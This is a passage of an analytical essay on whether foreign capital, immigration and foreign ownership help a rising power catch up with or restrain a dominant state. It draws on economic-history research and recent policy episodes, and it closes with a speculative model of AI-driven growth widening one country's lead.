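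Schularick and Steger then applied the same methods to about 55 countries in the late twentieth century and found no reliable effect. They attribute the difference to investment. Before 1914, money flowed mostly from rich countries to poorer ones, where investment rose. In recent decades, foreigners have bought a country's shares while its own residents bought shares abroad, which spreads risk but leaves little extra money for factories. The historical investment figures are rough, however, because historians partly inferred them from coal use and railway building. Foreigners financed much of that building, so the link between foreign capital and investment may look closer than it was.

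Even in the earlier era, the gain disappeared during the 1890s, when a crisis in Argentina spread to other borrowers and lending collapsed. A rising power that relied on foreign capital could lose that gain for a decade because of events elsewhere.

If these estimates are right, foreign capital would help a rising power only modestly. The rising power in the earlier example needed about 26 years to catch up. A lasting gain of 7 per cent would bring parity forward by about three and a half years, and a gain half that size would bring it forward by less than two years.

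### Foreign capital since 1970

Prasad, Rajan and Subramanian (2007), in *Foreign Capital and Economic Growth*, examined 56 developing countries between 1970 and 2004 and found that those relying less on foreign capital tended to grow faster. They measured this reliance by the current account balance, which is a country's saving minus its investment. A country with a surplus is a net lender abroad, and one with a deficit is a net borrower. They compared countries' average growth, allowing for initial income, life expectancy, trade policy, government budgets and the quality of institutions. A balance higher by 1 per cent of GDP went with growth about 0.1 percentage points a year faster. Leaving out the countries that received the most aid nearly doubled the estimate.

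This is almost exactly the opposite of the result for 1880 to 1913. Different measures do not explain the contrast, because Schularick and Steger also found a positive effect when they used net figures for the years after 1900.

Prasad and colleagues give two reasons why foreign money might do little for a poor country, or even harm it. Weak banks may be unable to pass the money on to promising manufacturers and may lend it for property instead, since buildings make good collateral. The inflow also raises the value of the currency, which makes exports more expensive. A shirt factory that sells to America could lose its customers because foreigners buying apartments in the capital have pushed up the currency. Among rich countries, and among the former communist countries after 1990, those that borrowed more grew faster, which fits this explanation.

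When Prasad and colleagues held domestic saving constant, the link between growth and the current account disappeared, so their result does not show that foreign capital slows growth. Fast-growing countries saved more, probably in part because households were slow to raise their spending as their incomes rose. Some countries also borrow because they are already in trouble. The safest reading is that developing countries did not generally grow faster by borrowing more, which is still a serious problem for the textbook argument that they lack only capital.

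Foreign direct investment looks better, since the fastest-growing developing countries received the most of it over the whole period. But the evidence that it caused their growth is weak, because companies also prefer to build plants in growing markets.

The United States, the dominant power, is now the world's largest borrower. In 2024 it took in more than $1 trillion net from abroad, nearly 4 per cent of its GDP. A rising power that wants foreign savings has to compete with the United States for them.

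### How earlier rising powers paid for their growth

The United States is the best precedent for a rising power that welcomed foreign money and people, but it paid for most of its own investment. *U.S. Foreign Financial Relations in the Twentieth Century* (2008), a chapter in the *Cambridge Economic History of the United States*, puts the foreign share of nineteenth-century investment at perhaps 6 per cent. In growth accounting, a share that small contributes only one or two tenths of a percentage point to the American economy's growth of about 4 per cent a year.

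The United States depended less on foreign capital than Australia, Argentina or Canada did, according to *International capital movements, domestic capital markets, and American economic growth, 1865–1914* (Davis and Gallman, 2001). Foreigners probably never owned as much as 10 per cent of the American capital stock. *Foreign Portfolio Investment When the United States was an Emerging Market* (Monge and Weiss, 2019) uses a government survey of 1869 to put foreign investment at 18.5 per cent of GDP. The two figures are compatible because a country's capital is usually worth several times its annual output. If American capital was worth two or three times GDP, foreigners owned about 6 to 9 per cent of it.

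Americans could finance their own investment because they saved more as they grew richer. Net investment rose from about 6.5 per cent of national income in the early nineteenth century to almost 20 per cent by its end, according to *International Capital Movements, Domestic Capital Markets, and American Economic Growth, 1820–1914* (2008), another chapter in the Cambridge history. In most years after 1897 the country either exported capital or imported very little, and Davis and Cull trace American capital into Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean.

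A small share can still matter if it pays for things that would not otherwise get built. Foreign investment was "critical on the margin", particularly in the railway age, according to the chapter that gives the 6 per cent figure. State governments sold bonds abroad to fund canals and railways, which needed large sums long before they earned anything. Eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted in the 1840s, and capital flowed out of the country. It returned within a decade, after revolutions in Europe and the discovery of gold in California. Monge and Weiss attribute its return partly to high yields. In 1853 a US Treasury bond paid almost 6 per cent, and British government debt slightly over 3 per cent.

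The countries that relied most on foreign capital, such as Canada and Australia, grew rich without becoming great powers. British lending transformed them because their populations were small, and the same amount would have made much less difference to the United States. A country large enough to balance a dominant power will usually have to fund most of its investment from its own savings.

Japan grew by nearly 10 per cent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s while its government kept most foreign companies out. The country paid for investment mainly from domestic savings and bought foreign technology through licences. IBM could manufacture in Japan only after it agreed to license its patents to Japanese competitors. The government could demand this because IBM badly wanted to sell in Japan, and Japanese firms had engineers who could use the patents.

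South Korea also restricted foreign ownership, but it borrowed heavily from abroad. By the mid-1980s its foreign debt was worth about half its annual output. The government guaranteed many of the loans and steered them to companies that met export targets. Korea is therefore evidence that a country can grow quickly without foreign owners, but not that it can do so without foreign money.

China began to admit foreign companies in 1979, but direct investment stayed at or below about 1 per cent of GDP through the 1980s, when the economy was growing by more than 9 per cent a year. Farm reform and new rural businesses contributed more to growth then. Direct investment surged to about 6 per cent of GDP in the mid-1990s, and by the early 2000s foreign-owned firms produced more than half of China's exports. They brought foreign customers and know-how. In many industries foreigners had to form joint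 ventures with Chinese firms, which gave local managers a chance to learn.

These cases can't show that restricting foreign companies speeds up growth. India also restricted them, and IBM left the country in 1978, but growth remained slow until the 1980s. Singapore invited multinationals in from the 1960s and grew about as fast as Korea. Foreign direct investment is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for rapid growth. All the fast growers had high investment and companies that learned to sell abroad, but they relied on foreign firms, licences or loans in different proportions.

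### Immigration and American counties

Immigration contributed far more to America's rise than foreign capital did. About 23.5 million immigrants arrived between 1880 and 1920, while the population grew from 50 million to 106 million. Some went home, but those who stayed and their children account for a large part of the increase. America's total output would surely have been smaller without them, but it is much harder to say whether they also made the average American richer.

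*Immigrants and the Making of America* (Sequeira, Nunn and Qian, 2019) tests whether immigration speeds up growth by comparing nearly 3,000 counties. A simple comparison would mislead because some immigrants chose booming places, while others could afford only poor land. The paper therefore looks for something that sent immigrants to one county and not another for reasons unrelated to the county's prospects.

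The researchers used each county's railway access and national immigration totals to predict its average share of immigrants between 1860 and 1920, then compared these predictions with its income in 2000. Immigrants usually travelled inland by train, and the number arriving in the country rose and fell sharply from decade to decade. A county that had a railway during a decade of high immigration should therefore have received more immigrants than one that got its railway just afterwards.

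Sequeira and colleagues estimated that a county where immigrants had averaged 4.9 per cent of the population, the middle of the range, had income per head about 13 per cent higher in 2000 than one with no immigrants. They also found more schooling, less poverty and less unemployment, and no sign that the gains came at the expense of nearby counties.

This method could mistake the effect of railways for the effect of immigration. Counties that got a railway early had it during more decades of immigration, but they may also have grown rich because of the railway itself. The original article includes a control meant to account for how long each county had been connected. Adema (2026) shows in *Immigrants and the Making of America*, a comment on that article, that the control did not work.

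The control was the logarithm of the number of years since the railway arrived. Because 127 counties never had a railway and zero has no logarithm, the researchers first added one year to every county's total. This gave the 127 counties a value of 0 and all the others a value between 4.4 and 5.1. The gap between 0 and 4.4 is much wider than the differences among connected counties, so the control mostly measured whether a county had ever had a railway and did little to separate counties connected in 1850 from those connected in 1900.

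Adema repeated the analysis with several better controls. The table gives the estimated effect on a county's income per head in 2000 if its average share of immigrants had been one percentage point higher.

| How the analysis controls for the railway | Effect on income |
|---|---|
| Original control | +2.6% |
| Original control, plus an indicator for counties without a railway | −2.0% |
| Original control, leaving out counties without a railway | −2.3% |
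| A separate indicator for each decade of connection | −2.8% |
| Proportion of decades in which the county had a railway | +1.3% |

The large benefit disappears in every corrected version. Counties that got their railway ten years earlier were about 3 per cent richer in 2000, so the original estimate of immigration's benefit probably included the advantages of an early railway. The estimated gains in manufacturing before 1930 also shrink and are no longer statistically significant.

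However, the negative numbers are not good evidence that immigrants made counties poorer. The method relies on differences in immigration between only seven decades, and those differences could match other things that affected growth by chance. Adema tested this by shuffling the seven national totals at random and running the original analysis again. Although the shuffled totals no longer matched the real history of immigration, they produced a statistically significant benefit 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 2.5 per cent for a sound test. After allowing for this problem, the plausible effect of one extra percentage point of immigrants ranges from a loss of 12 per cent to a gain of 8 per cent. Adema concludes that the method can't show whether immigration made counties richer or poorer.

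The best-known evidence that mass immigration made American places richer in the long run therefore no longer holds up, and the question is open again. To act as a counterweight, a country needs only a larger economy, but its voters care about their own incomes. Sequeira and colleagues cite Claudia Goldin's work on American cities between 1890 and 1903, in which a one-percentage-point rise in the foreign-born share went with wages 1 to 1.5 per cent lower. They also cite Marco Tabellini's study of 180 cities between 1910 and 1930, which found economic gains alongside a political backlash. The policy that had enlarged the American workforce became so unpopular that Congress replaced it with strict quotas in 1921 and 1924.

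### Skilled migrants and the quotas of the 1920s

The evidence is better for migrants who bring skills that the host country lacks. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, thousands of Huguenots (French Protestants) moved to Prussia. Many were trained in textile techniques that Prussians had not mastered. Erik Hornung's *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (2014) finds that in 1802, Prussian textile workshops were substantially more productive in towns where more Huguenots had settled a century earlier.

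Huguenots might have chosen towns that were going to prosper anyway. Hornung deals with this by using population losses from the Thirty Years' War, because Prussia's rulers directed many of the refugees to towns that war and plague had emptied. This works only if the wartime losses had no other lasting effect on textile production, which is reasonable but not certain. Conditions also favoured immigration, because the towns had spare houses and land and the newcomers knew a trade that their neighbours could learn. Immigrants to a crowded city with an established industry would have less to offer it.

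The American quotas make it possible to test the effect of restricting immigration, because they cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe much more than from the north and west. Petra Moser and Shmuel San, in *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (2020), estimate that the United States lost more than 1,100 scientists because of the quotas. They also find that in research fields where scientists from the restricted countries had been active, invention by American scientists fell by about two thirds relative to other fields, and the gap lasted into the 1960s. Some inventors may have moved to other fields, so the national loss was probably smaller than two thirds.

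The loss of ordinary workers had less effect, because labourers are easier to replace than specialists, at least while other sources of labour remain open. Ran Abramitzky and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*, find that cities replaced the lost European workers with Americans from elsewhere and with immigrants from Mexico and Canada, whom the quotas did not cover. Farmers bought more machinery. American-born workers in the places that lost immigrants gained nothing compared with workers elsewhere.

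### AI researchers and visas

AI research depends on a small number of specialists, so skilled immigration should matter a great deal to it. MacroPolo, an American research group that studied China's economy, tracked researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. American institutions employed 59 per cent of them in 2019 and 42 per cent in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Nearly half of the 2022 group had earned their first degree in China. Conference papers are an imperfect guide, because leading companies now publish less of their best work.

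China's gains seem to come mainly from training more researchers and keeping more of them, rather than from researchers leaving America. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment reported in late 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost models surprised American competitors that January, found that more than half of its researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

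American policy has become less welcoming. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in sensitive fields, though President Trump said in August that 600,000 Chinese students could come. In September he imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for a year, on new applications for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The charge applied to workers outside the country, and the government later exempted most people in the United States who were changing from another visa, so AI companies could still hire foreign students from American universities without paying it. This protects the usual route into American AI research, but only for people who come to study, and fewer came that autumn.

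China moved the other way in October 2025, when it introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without a job offer. Many Chinese people objected online that their own graduates could not find work, and the published rules did not make clear what jobs visa holders could take. China also has little experience of absorbing foreigners, and most of its laboratories work in Chinese. The visa may attract some researchers whom America turns away, but China can gain more, and faster, by persuading its own graduates to stay. A smaller rising power with few universities does not have that option and would need foreigners much more.

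### When openness seems to help

Foreign loans and share purchases are most useful to a country that has profitable projects but too little saving to pay for them. Canada was in that position in 1900, but China was not in 2000. The money also has to add to investment, and the projects have to earn enough to repay it. Egypt borrowed in the 1870s partly to repay earlier loans, and defaulted in 1876. Long-term borrowing in a country's own currency reduces the danger of a crisis, but lenders seldom offer such terms to governments they do not yet trust.

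How much direct investment speeds up growth depends less on a shortage of savings than on whether local people can learn from the foreign firms. Workers need enough education to absorb the techniques, and local suppliers need a chance to sell to the new plants. A large country can also bargain for licences or joint ventures in return for access to its market, as Japan and China did. Investors would probably go elsewhere if a small country made the same demands.

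Immigration enlarges an economy most reliably when employers have jobs to fill and the country has capital and housing for the newcomers. America's open land and expanding factories met these conditions in the nineteenth century. Skilled migrants can also raise productivity, but they need laboratories or companies that can use their knowledge and colleagues who can learn from them. They also need some confidence that they can stay, which the United States failed to give Qian Xuesen.

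## Whether foreign owners make states more restrained

Even if foreign capital does little for a rising power's growth, its owners might still change how governments behave. They may discourage their home government from attacking the host country, where their property is. For example, Washington might go easy on China because American companies have factories there. The host government may also treat foreign investors and their home countries better because it wants their money. Washington might go easy on Japan, for instance, because Japanese investors buy US government bonds.

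Most research tests only whether countries with more foreign investment fight less, which mixes the owners' influence on their home government with their influence on the host government. Owners can vote and lobby at home, but in the host country they can often only sell or stop investing. Selling is a weak threat because a shareholder has to find a buyer, so the company keeps its capital and the seller bears the loss if the price falls. The host government notices the sale mainly when it next needs to borrow.

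A host's restraint toward foreign owners can weaken the restraint of those owners' governments. In *Globalization and International Conflict*, Polachek, Seiglie and Xiang model a host that takes more of foreign owners' profits as their government becomes more hostile. The home government weighs that loss against what it might gain from hostility. If its investors earn $10 billion a year in the host, and a hostile act would raise the share they lose from 10 to 30 per cent, the act costs them $2 billion a year. In this model, the home government holds back because the host is ready to punish foreign owners. A host that could bind itself never to touch their property would attract more investors but lose some influence over their governments.

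### How investment might prevent a war

The usual explanation for why foreign investment would restrain states is that it makes war more expensive. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, object that an opponent can exploit the extra expense. In their example, two states dispute $100 and each has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost State A $20 and State B between $0 and $40, but only B knows its own cost. They assume A makes a single offer of $30, which is what an average opponent would expect to gain from fighting. B accepts the offer or fights, and it fights if its costs are below $20. Now suppose each state also earns $10 from investment that a war would end. A knows that B has more to lose and cuts the offer to $20, so B fights in the same cases as before.

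The example leaves out that A would lose its own $10 too. If A makes the offer with the best average result for itself, it offers $40 with or without the investment. The investment lowers B's chance of fighting from a quarter to zero, because accepting is then worth $50 to B, as much as a war that cost it nothing. Polachek and Xiang reached a similar conclusion in later game-theory work, so the simple argument about cost still holds.

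Gartzke and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which a government damages a valuable tie to prove that it is serious. Accepting a financial loss shows how much it cares, whereas any government can threaten war. During the Agadir crisis of 1911, when France and Germany quarrelled over Morocco, French and British banks withdrew money from Germany and caused a financial crisis there. In November Germany accepted French control of Morocco, but it also received part of the French Congo, so financial pressure was not its only reason to settle. Afterwards the German central bank built up its gold reserves, which made the same pressure less likely to work again.

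Gartzke and colleagues interpret the Suez crisis in the same way, arguing that American sales of pounds showed Britain that the United States meant what it said. But the pressure restrained Britain rather than the United States, which was the dominant power.

In *Observing the capitalist peace*, Dafoe and Kelsey (2014) looked for this kind of signalling in six cases where it should have been easiest to find. They searched press reports and government documents for evidence that people inferred a government's resolve from its losses in the markets. They concluded that such signals may matter in major conflicts but probably explain little of the link between open capital markets and peace.

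### The link between investment and peace

The link between foreign investment and restraint looks strong. Gartzke and colleagues studied pairs of countries between 1951 and 1985 that shared a border or included a major power. They counted new disputes in which one country threatened, displayed or used force against the other. For neighbours that were not allies and were otherwise average, the risk was 1.05 per cent a year. It was 0.28 per cent when exposure to direct investment and openness to capital were both one standard deviation higher. Over thirty years, that difference would reduce the chance of at least one dispute from about 27 per cent to 8 per cent.

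The estimate uses only about a tenth of the data because figures for direct investment were scarce. It also counts each country's total foreign investment, regardless of who the investors are, so two countries full of foreign factories would score highly even if neither had invested in the other. The result is therefore better evidence about open economies in general than about whether owners restrain their own governments.

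Polachek and colleagues measured investment flows between pairs of countries from 1990 to 2000 and scored news reports about each pair from hostile to friendly. They found that 10 per cent more investment went with 3.3 per cent more net cooperation, while 10 per cent more trade went with 7.7 per cent more. Most of the events they scored fell far short of war, so the study is better evidence about diplomatic relations than about fighting. Bussmann's *Foreign direct investment and militarized international conflict* (2010) covers disputes in which people died. Between 1980 and 2000, countries that received more foreign direct investment, or already had more of it, were less likely to start such a dispute.

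Lee and Mitchell (2012), in *Foreign Direct Investment and Territorial Disputes*, found that investment between two countries had no effect on whether one made a new claim to the other's land. New claims became rarer as investment grew worldwide, but much else changed over the same period. Once two countries had a dispute, more investment between them made serious violence less likely and peaceful management more likely. This effect was stronger where the two had already used or threatened force over the same issue. If these results are right, foreign owners don't make governments less ambitious but may make them more careful about how they pursue their aims.

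Migration shows no such benefit. *International Migration* (2018) examines military conflict between countries from 1960 to 2000 and finds that migration out of poorer countries, whether to rich countries or to other poor ones, is associated with more conflict. Wars and persecution also drive people across borders, so this association could easily overstate how much migration contributes to conflict. Still, the finding does not support the hope that a rising power could make itself safer by admitting its neighbours' workers.

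### Why peaceful countries attract investment

Companies build factories where they expect peace, and this reverse causation also makes investment seem to promote peace more than it does. Americans invest heavily in Canada partly because nobody expects the two countries to fight.

Polachek and colleagues estimated that, in percentage terms, good relations affected investment about three times as much as investment affected relations. To separate the two effects, they assumed that things like schooling and telephone lines attract investors but don't otherwise affect a country's relations with others. That is doubtful, since educated and well-equipped countries may get on better with others for many reasons besides investment. Bussmann also allowed for effects in both directions and still found that investment reduced the risk of deadly disputes, and that such disputes reduced investment.

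Investment can rise before peace without helping to cause it, because investors look ahead. Carter, Wellhausen and Huth (2019), in *International Law, Territorial Disputes, and Foreign Direct Investment*, found that investors put more money into countries with territorial disputes when the signs pointed towards peace, even before any settlement. Many researchers try to identify the cause by comparing disputes with the previous year's investment, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that investors were responding to the prospect of peace.

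Foreign investment also follows political alignment more closely than it used to. Aiyar and Malacrino studied almost 300,000 new foreign projects from 2003 to 2022 and found that companies favoured countries politically aligned with their own, and did so increasingly after 2018. Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Global Linkages*, report that direct and portfolio investment between rival blocs fell relative to investment within each bloc after Russia invaded Ukraine. Foreign ownership is therefore becoming scarcer between rivals, where it would be most useful as a restraint.

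Research on trade handles this problem better. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* uses the improvement of air transport relative to shipping, which changed the cost of trade for largely non-political reasons. It finds that trade reduced both the likelihood and the intensity of conflict between 1962 and 2014. But Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, finds a link between trade and peace for pairs of democracies and little or none for other pairs, which would include the United States and China. Nobody has a comparably convincing test for foreign ownership. It probably makes states somewhat more restrained, but the published estimates are best read as upper limits on the effect.

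### Britain and the United States in 1895

In the 1890s Britain was the dominant power and the United States was a rising one. By the end of the decade, British investors owned about $2.5 billion of American railway bonds, shares and other assets, far more than all other foreigners combined. If investors who own assets in a rising power restrain the dominant power, these investors should have restrained Britain.

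Dependence on British capital did not restrain the United States in 1895, when it came close to war with Britain over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. In July the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain submit the dispute to arbitration, and in late November the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused. On 17 December President Cleveland asked Congress to pay for a commission that would determine the border, and said the United States should resist if Britain took land on the wrong side of it. British investors sold American securities, prices in New York collapsed on 20 December, and gold left the country when the Treasury was already short of it. Congress still approved the commission unanimously, and Cleveland did not withdraw his demand.

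The British cabinet gave way in January 1896 and agreed to negotiate over arbitration. British investments had been just as large in November, so they can't explain the change by themselves. By January, ministers knew the Americans were serious. They also had a new quarrel with Germany, whose emperor had congratulated the president of the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa, on defeating a British raid. The Royal Navy was much stronger than the American fleet but had to watch France and Russia as well. Canada would have been hard to defend, and Britain relied on American grain. Britain also lost little by arbitration, since the tribunal awarded British Guiana about 90 per cent of the disputed land in 1899. The investments probably made war less attractive, but the strategic reasons were enough without them.

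British investors owned much of the Transvaal's gold industry. The mining magnate Cecil Rhodes helped organise the failed Jameson Raid against it, and Britain went to war with the Transvaal in 1899. In 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela after it stopped paying its foreign debts. Owners may want their government to keep the peace with a host that could destroy their property in a war, but to use force against one too weak to resist. A rising power would need considerable strength before it could count on foreign owners for protection.

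### Why investors did not prevent war in 1914

*Commercial Peace Update* (2005), a post by an international relations scholar on the blog Duck of Minerva, calls the First World War the "three-word answer" to the claim that trade causes peace. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers, and London banks and insurers served German merchants and shipowners. In the last days of July 1914, City of London bankers begged the government to stay out of the war. They understood their interests and could speak to ministers directly, yet Britain declared war on 4 August, after Germany invaded Belgium.

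Some defenders of the commercial peace reply that the First World War began where ties were weak. Austria-Hungary had bought most of Serbia's exports until a tariff dispute in 1906, after which Serbia found other customers and borrowed from France. That helps explain how the crisis started but not why it spread. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914 even though it supplied nearly half of Russia's imports and German companies such as Siemens had large factories there.

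Foreign capital even helped some governments prepare for war. French savers had put about a quarter of their foreign investments into Russia, France's ally, and the French government encouraged loans for railways that could carry Russian troops towards Germany. The savers lost their money when the Bolsheviks repudiated the debt in 1918. French money strengthened one coalition against another, as a counterweight strategy would require, but gave nobody a reason to avoid war.

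A single war can't disprove a claim about probabilities, and even Gartzke and colleagues' low-risk pairs of states would have had some disputes. But the outbreak of war in 1914 is a serious counterexample because many of the conditions for restraint were present at once. The governments believed their security was at stake and accepted the financial losses.

### What happens to foreign property in a conflict

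Most countries promise by treaty to protect foreign investors. Pairs of countries have signed nearly 2,700 of these treaties, according to Allee and Peinhardt (2011) in *Contingent Credibility*. Lee and Johnston argue in *Improving Reputation BIT by BIT* that a treaty reassures investors because it signals that a powerful country can force the host to comply. A treaty is therefore more useful against Bolivia than against the United States, which other countries can't easily force to comply.

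Before the First World War, Germans invested in the United States, a neutral country with a good reputation for property rights. In February 1917, German submarines began sinking neutral ships without warning, although this endangered both peace with the United States and German property there. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October, and a new official, the Alien Property Custodian, took over German assets worth roughly half a billion dollars. He sold many of them to Americans. Sterling Products bought Bayer's American business, including its aspirin, for about $5.3 million in 1918, and a foundation set up to help American industry paid about $250,000 for more than 4,000 chemical patents.

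In 1928 Congress agreed to return 80 per cent of the property or the proceeds, but it suspended the payments in 1934. The United States seized German assets again during the Second World War and afterwards refused to return most of them. Bayer recovered full rights to its name in the United States only in 1994, as part of a $1 billion purchase. The 1917 act still supports the embargo on Cuba. For most other emergencies, presidents now use a 1977 law that lets them freeze foreign property without a declaration of war.

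Russia had prepared for sanctions before Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves in 2022. It had sharply reduced its dollar holdings after 2014, but it moved much of the money into euros, and the European Union joined the freeze. About €210 billion of the frozen reserves is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Only about $5 billion is in the United States. In 2024 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and repay the loans from the earnings on the frozen assets.

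In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, so that a single member could no longer end it by blocking its six-month renewal. EU leaders could not agree to back a larger loan with the assets themselves, so they borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine instead. Belgium had objected most strongly because it feared lawsuits, Russian retaliation against Euroclear's assets in Russia, and damage to Europe's reputation among other foreign investors. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow that month.

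European governments' treatment of Russia's reserves is some of the better evidence that foreign owners can restrain the state that hosts their assets. These governments were willing to block Russia's access to its money but hesitated to take it outright, partly because other countries' central banks might then keep their reserves elsewhere. The owners who mattered were therefore mostly outside the dispute. The restraint protected Russia's legal title, which is worth little to Russia while it can't spend the money.

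### Foreign investors against Washington

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill whose Section 899 would have raised taxes on investors from countries with taxes that Congress considered unfair to American companies, including taxes on digital services and part of a global minimum tax on large firms. The investors' tax rates on American income would have risen by 5 percentage points a year, up to 20 points, and foreign government funds would have lost their usual exemption. Congress's estimators expected the measure to raise about $116 billion over ten years but to lose money in the final years, because foreigners would invest less.

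Foreign companies and the American fund industry lobbied hard against the measure. On 16 June Senate Republicans published a milder version, with a limit of 15 points and a later start. Ten days later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, asked Congress to drop the measure because the other G7 governments had agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the minimum tax. President Trump signed the bill in July without the measure. Almost 150 countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

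The dates suggest that investors helped to soften the proposal and that the deal between governments killed it. If investors alone had defeated it, Washington would not have needed to wait for a concession. It got much of what the tax was meant to obtain, and Republican leaders said they would revive the measure if other countries backed out of the deal. Foreign owners' investments had given the strongest state a way to threaten their governments, and had not protected the owners from it.

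The bond market probably had more influence in April 2025. Interest rates on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 4 per cent to 4.5 per cent in the week after Trump announced his tariffs, and on 9 April he suspended many of them for 90 days. He said he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting "a little queasy". But foreigners own only about a third of these bonds, and their total holdings barely fell that month. American investors and hedge funds may have done most of the selling. Trump also kept a 10 per cent tariff on most countries and raised the tariff on China.

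In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over his plan to acquire Greenland. American share prices fell by about 2 per cent on 20 January, and he withdrew the threat the next day after talks with NATO's secretary general. Markets can evidently make a president reconsider, at least when backing down does him little harm. But an American pension fund that sells its shares has the same effect as a Danish one, so it is hard to credit foreign ownership in particular.

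### Who gains from the investment pledges

Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, counts $10.5 trillion of investment commitments to the United States from all sources since 2025, including $5.3 trillion from foreign governments. The United Arab Emirates promised $1.4 trillion, Qatar $1.2 trillion, Japan roughly $1 trillion, Saudi Arabia $600 billion and India nearly $500 billion. China, which has the most reason to want leverage over Washington, has almost no part in this. Rostoum counts only $1.4 billion of Chinese direct investment.

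Rostoum warns that some of the money may never arrive, and this seems to understate the risk. The governments' share is nearly as large as the $5.7 trillion or so of all foreign direct investment in the United States at the end of 2024. Qatar's figure is more than five times its annual output. The White House described that figure as "economic exchange", which includes Qatari purchases of American aircraft.

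An investor has the most influence before it spends its money, because it can still walk away. Once it has built a factory, the host can change the terms, a problem that economists call the obsolescing bargain. Many of these investors were in a weak position from the start, because they had promised to invest to avoid tariffs. Japan agreed in 2025 to provide $550 billion for projects that Trump would choose. If Japan refuses to fund one, he can raise tariffs. After Japan has recovered its money, the United States takes 90 per cent of the profits. In January 2026 he threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean cars because the parliament in Seoul had not yet approved the country's investment pledge. The Supreme Court ruled against his emergency tariffs the following month, but the ruling did not cover the tariffs on cars.

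The Gulf states are in a better position because they have money that American AI companies want and less to fear from tariffs. They also want advanced chips, and Washington approved large sales to Emirati and Saudi companies in November 2025, so each side can withhold something the other wants. But Rostoum points out that American law may forbid a company from sharing controlled technology even with investors whose purchase the government has approved. She worries that foreign investors could influence the companies that supply the American military. Her main example is Anthropic, which refused to remove limits on military uses of its models and sued after the Pentagon blacklisted it, but she gives no evidence that foreign shareholders had asked it to resist.

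Factories may give foreign owners more influence than shares do, because factories employ voters. Foreign-owned companies employ more than eight million people in the United States, and governors and members of Congress compete to attract them. In September 2025 immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. The South Korean government got them home in about a week. Trump said he did not want to frighten off investors, and American officials agreed to make it easier for Korean technicians to work at such sites. South Korea had promised $350 billion less than two months earlier, but that did not prevent the raid.

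## Whether a country leading in AI could outgrow open rivals

If foreign owners restrain a strong state only a little, its rivals need economies large enough to resist it. The earlier calculations assumed that a rising power could catch up by growing faster than the dominant power. Advanced AI might instead make the country already ahead grow fastest, widening its lead.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world simply by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He describes the essay as speculative.

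### Why growth might keep accelerating

A country can invest its output in more machines, but it can't quickly add workers to run them, so growth from investment alone tends to slow. Davidson assumes AI that can do both physical and mental work. A country could then invest its output in computers and robots, and use the extra output they produce to build still more of them.

By itself, this loop would make growth fast but steady. If a country reinvests the same fraction of its output each year and every machine yields the same return, its growth rate doesn't change. But if AI researchers also make discoveries that raise each machine's output, the growth rate rises as the economy expands, because a larger economy can run more of these researchers. Such growth is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30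 years, and Davidson thinks it plausible that doublings could eventually take weeks.

He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is a constant that determines how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY0). A real economy would run short of energy or materials first, so the equation can describe only the years before growth meets such limits.

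Suppose that two blocs have outputs of 60 and 40 and exchange neither goods nor ideas. If each bloc's annual growth rate is k times its output, and k is 0.001, the larger bloc initially grows at 6 per cent a year and the smaller at 4 per cent. In the model, the larger bloc's output would become infinite after 16 years and 8 months.

| Time | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
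| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Halfway to the limit (8 years 4 months) | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Nine tenths of the way (15 years) | 600 | 100 | 86% |

By the fifteenth year, the larger bloc is growing by 60 per cent a year and the smaller by 10 per cent. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the larger bloc's share would have stayed at 60 per cent.

The smaller bloc still multiplies its output two and a half times in 15 years, an extraordinary success by past standards. Its share of total output falls only because the larger bloc grows much faster. The larger bloc would have to grow nearly 200-fold to produce 99 per cent of the total, so its final share depends on how far an economy can expand before it reaches physical limits. If its growth stopped after a tenfold expansion, it would have 86 per cent, and the smaller bloc could then start to catch up.

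### When the rivals are larger

Under the same equation, the leader can also fall behind. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. Davidson points out that if every country got the technology at once and all the others traded freely with one another, they would form a bloc with 75 per cent of world output and outgrow the United States. With k still at 0.001, the bloc would start at 7.5 per cent growth and the United States at 2.5 per cent. Halfway to the bloc's limit, their outputs would have risen from 75 and 25 to 150 and 30. Nine tenths of the way, they would be 750 and about 36, and the American share would have fallen below 5 per cent.

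Two separate blocs of 37.5 would each grow at 3.75 per cent, and by opening to each other they would double that rate. This is the strongest support for the counterweight argument in the debate. The blocs would not need shareholders in American companies or friends in Washington. But the openness that matters here is mainly to trade and technology, and the rivals need it among themselves more than with the United States.

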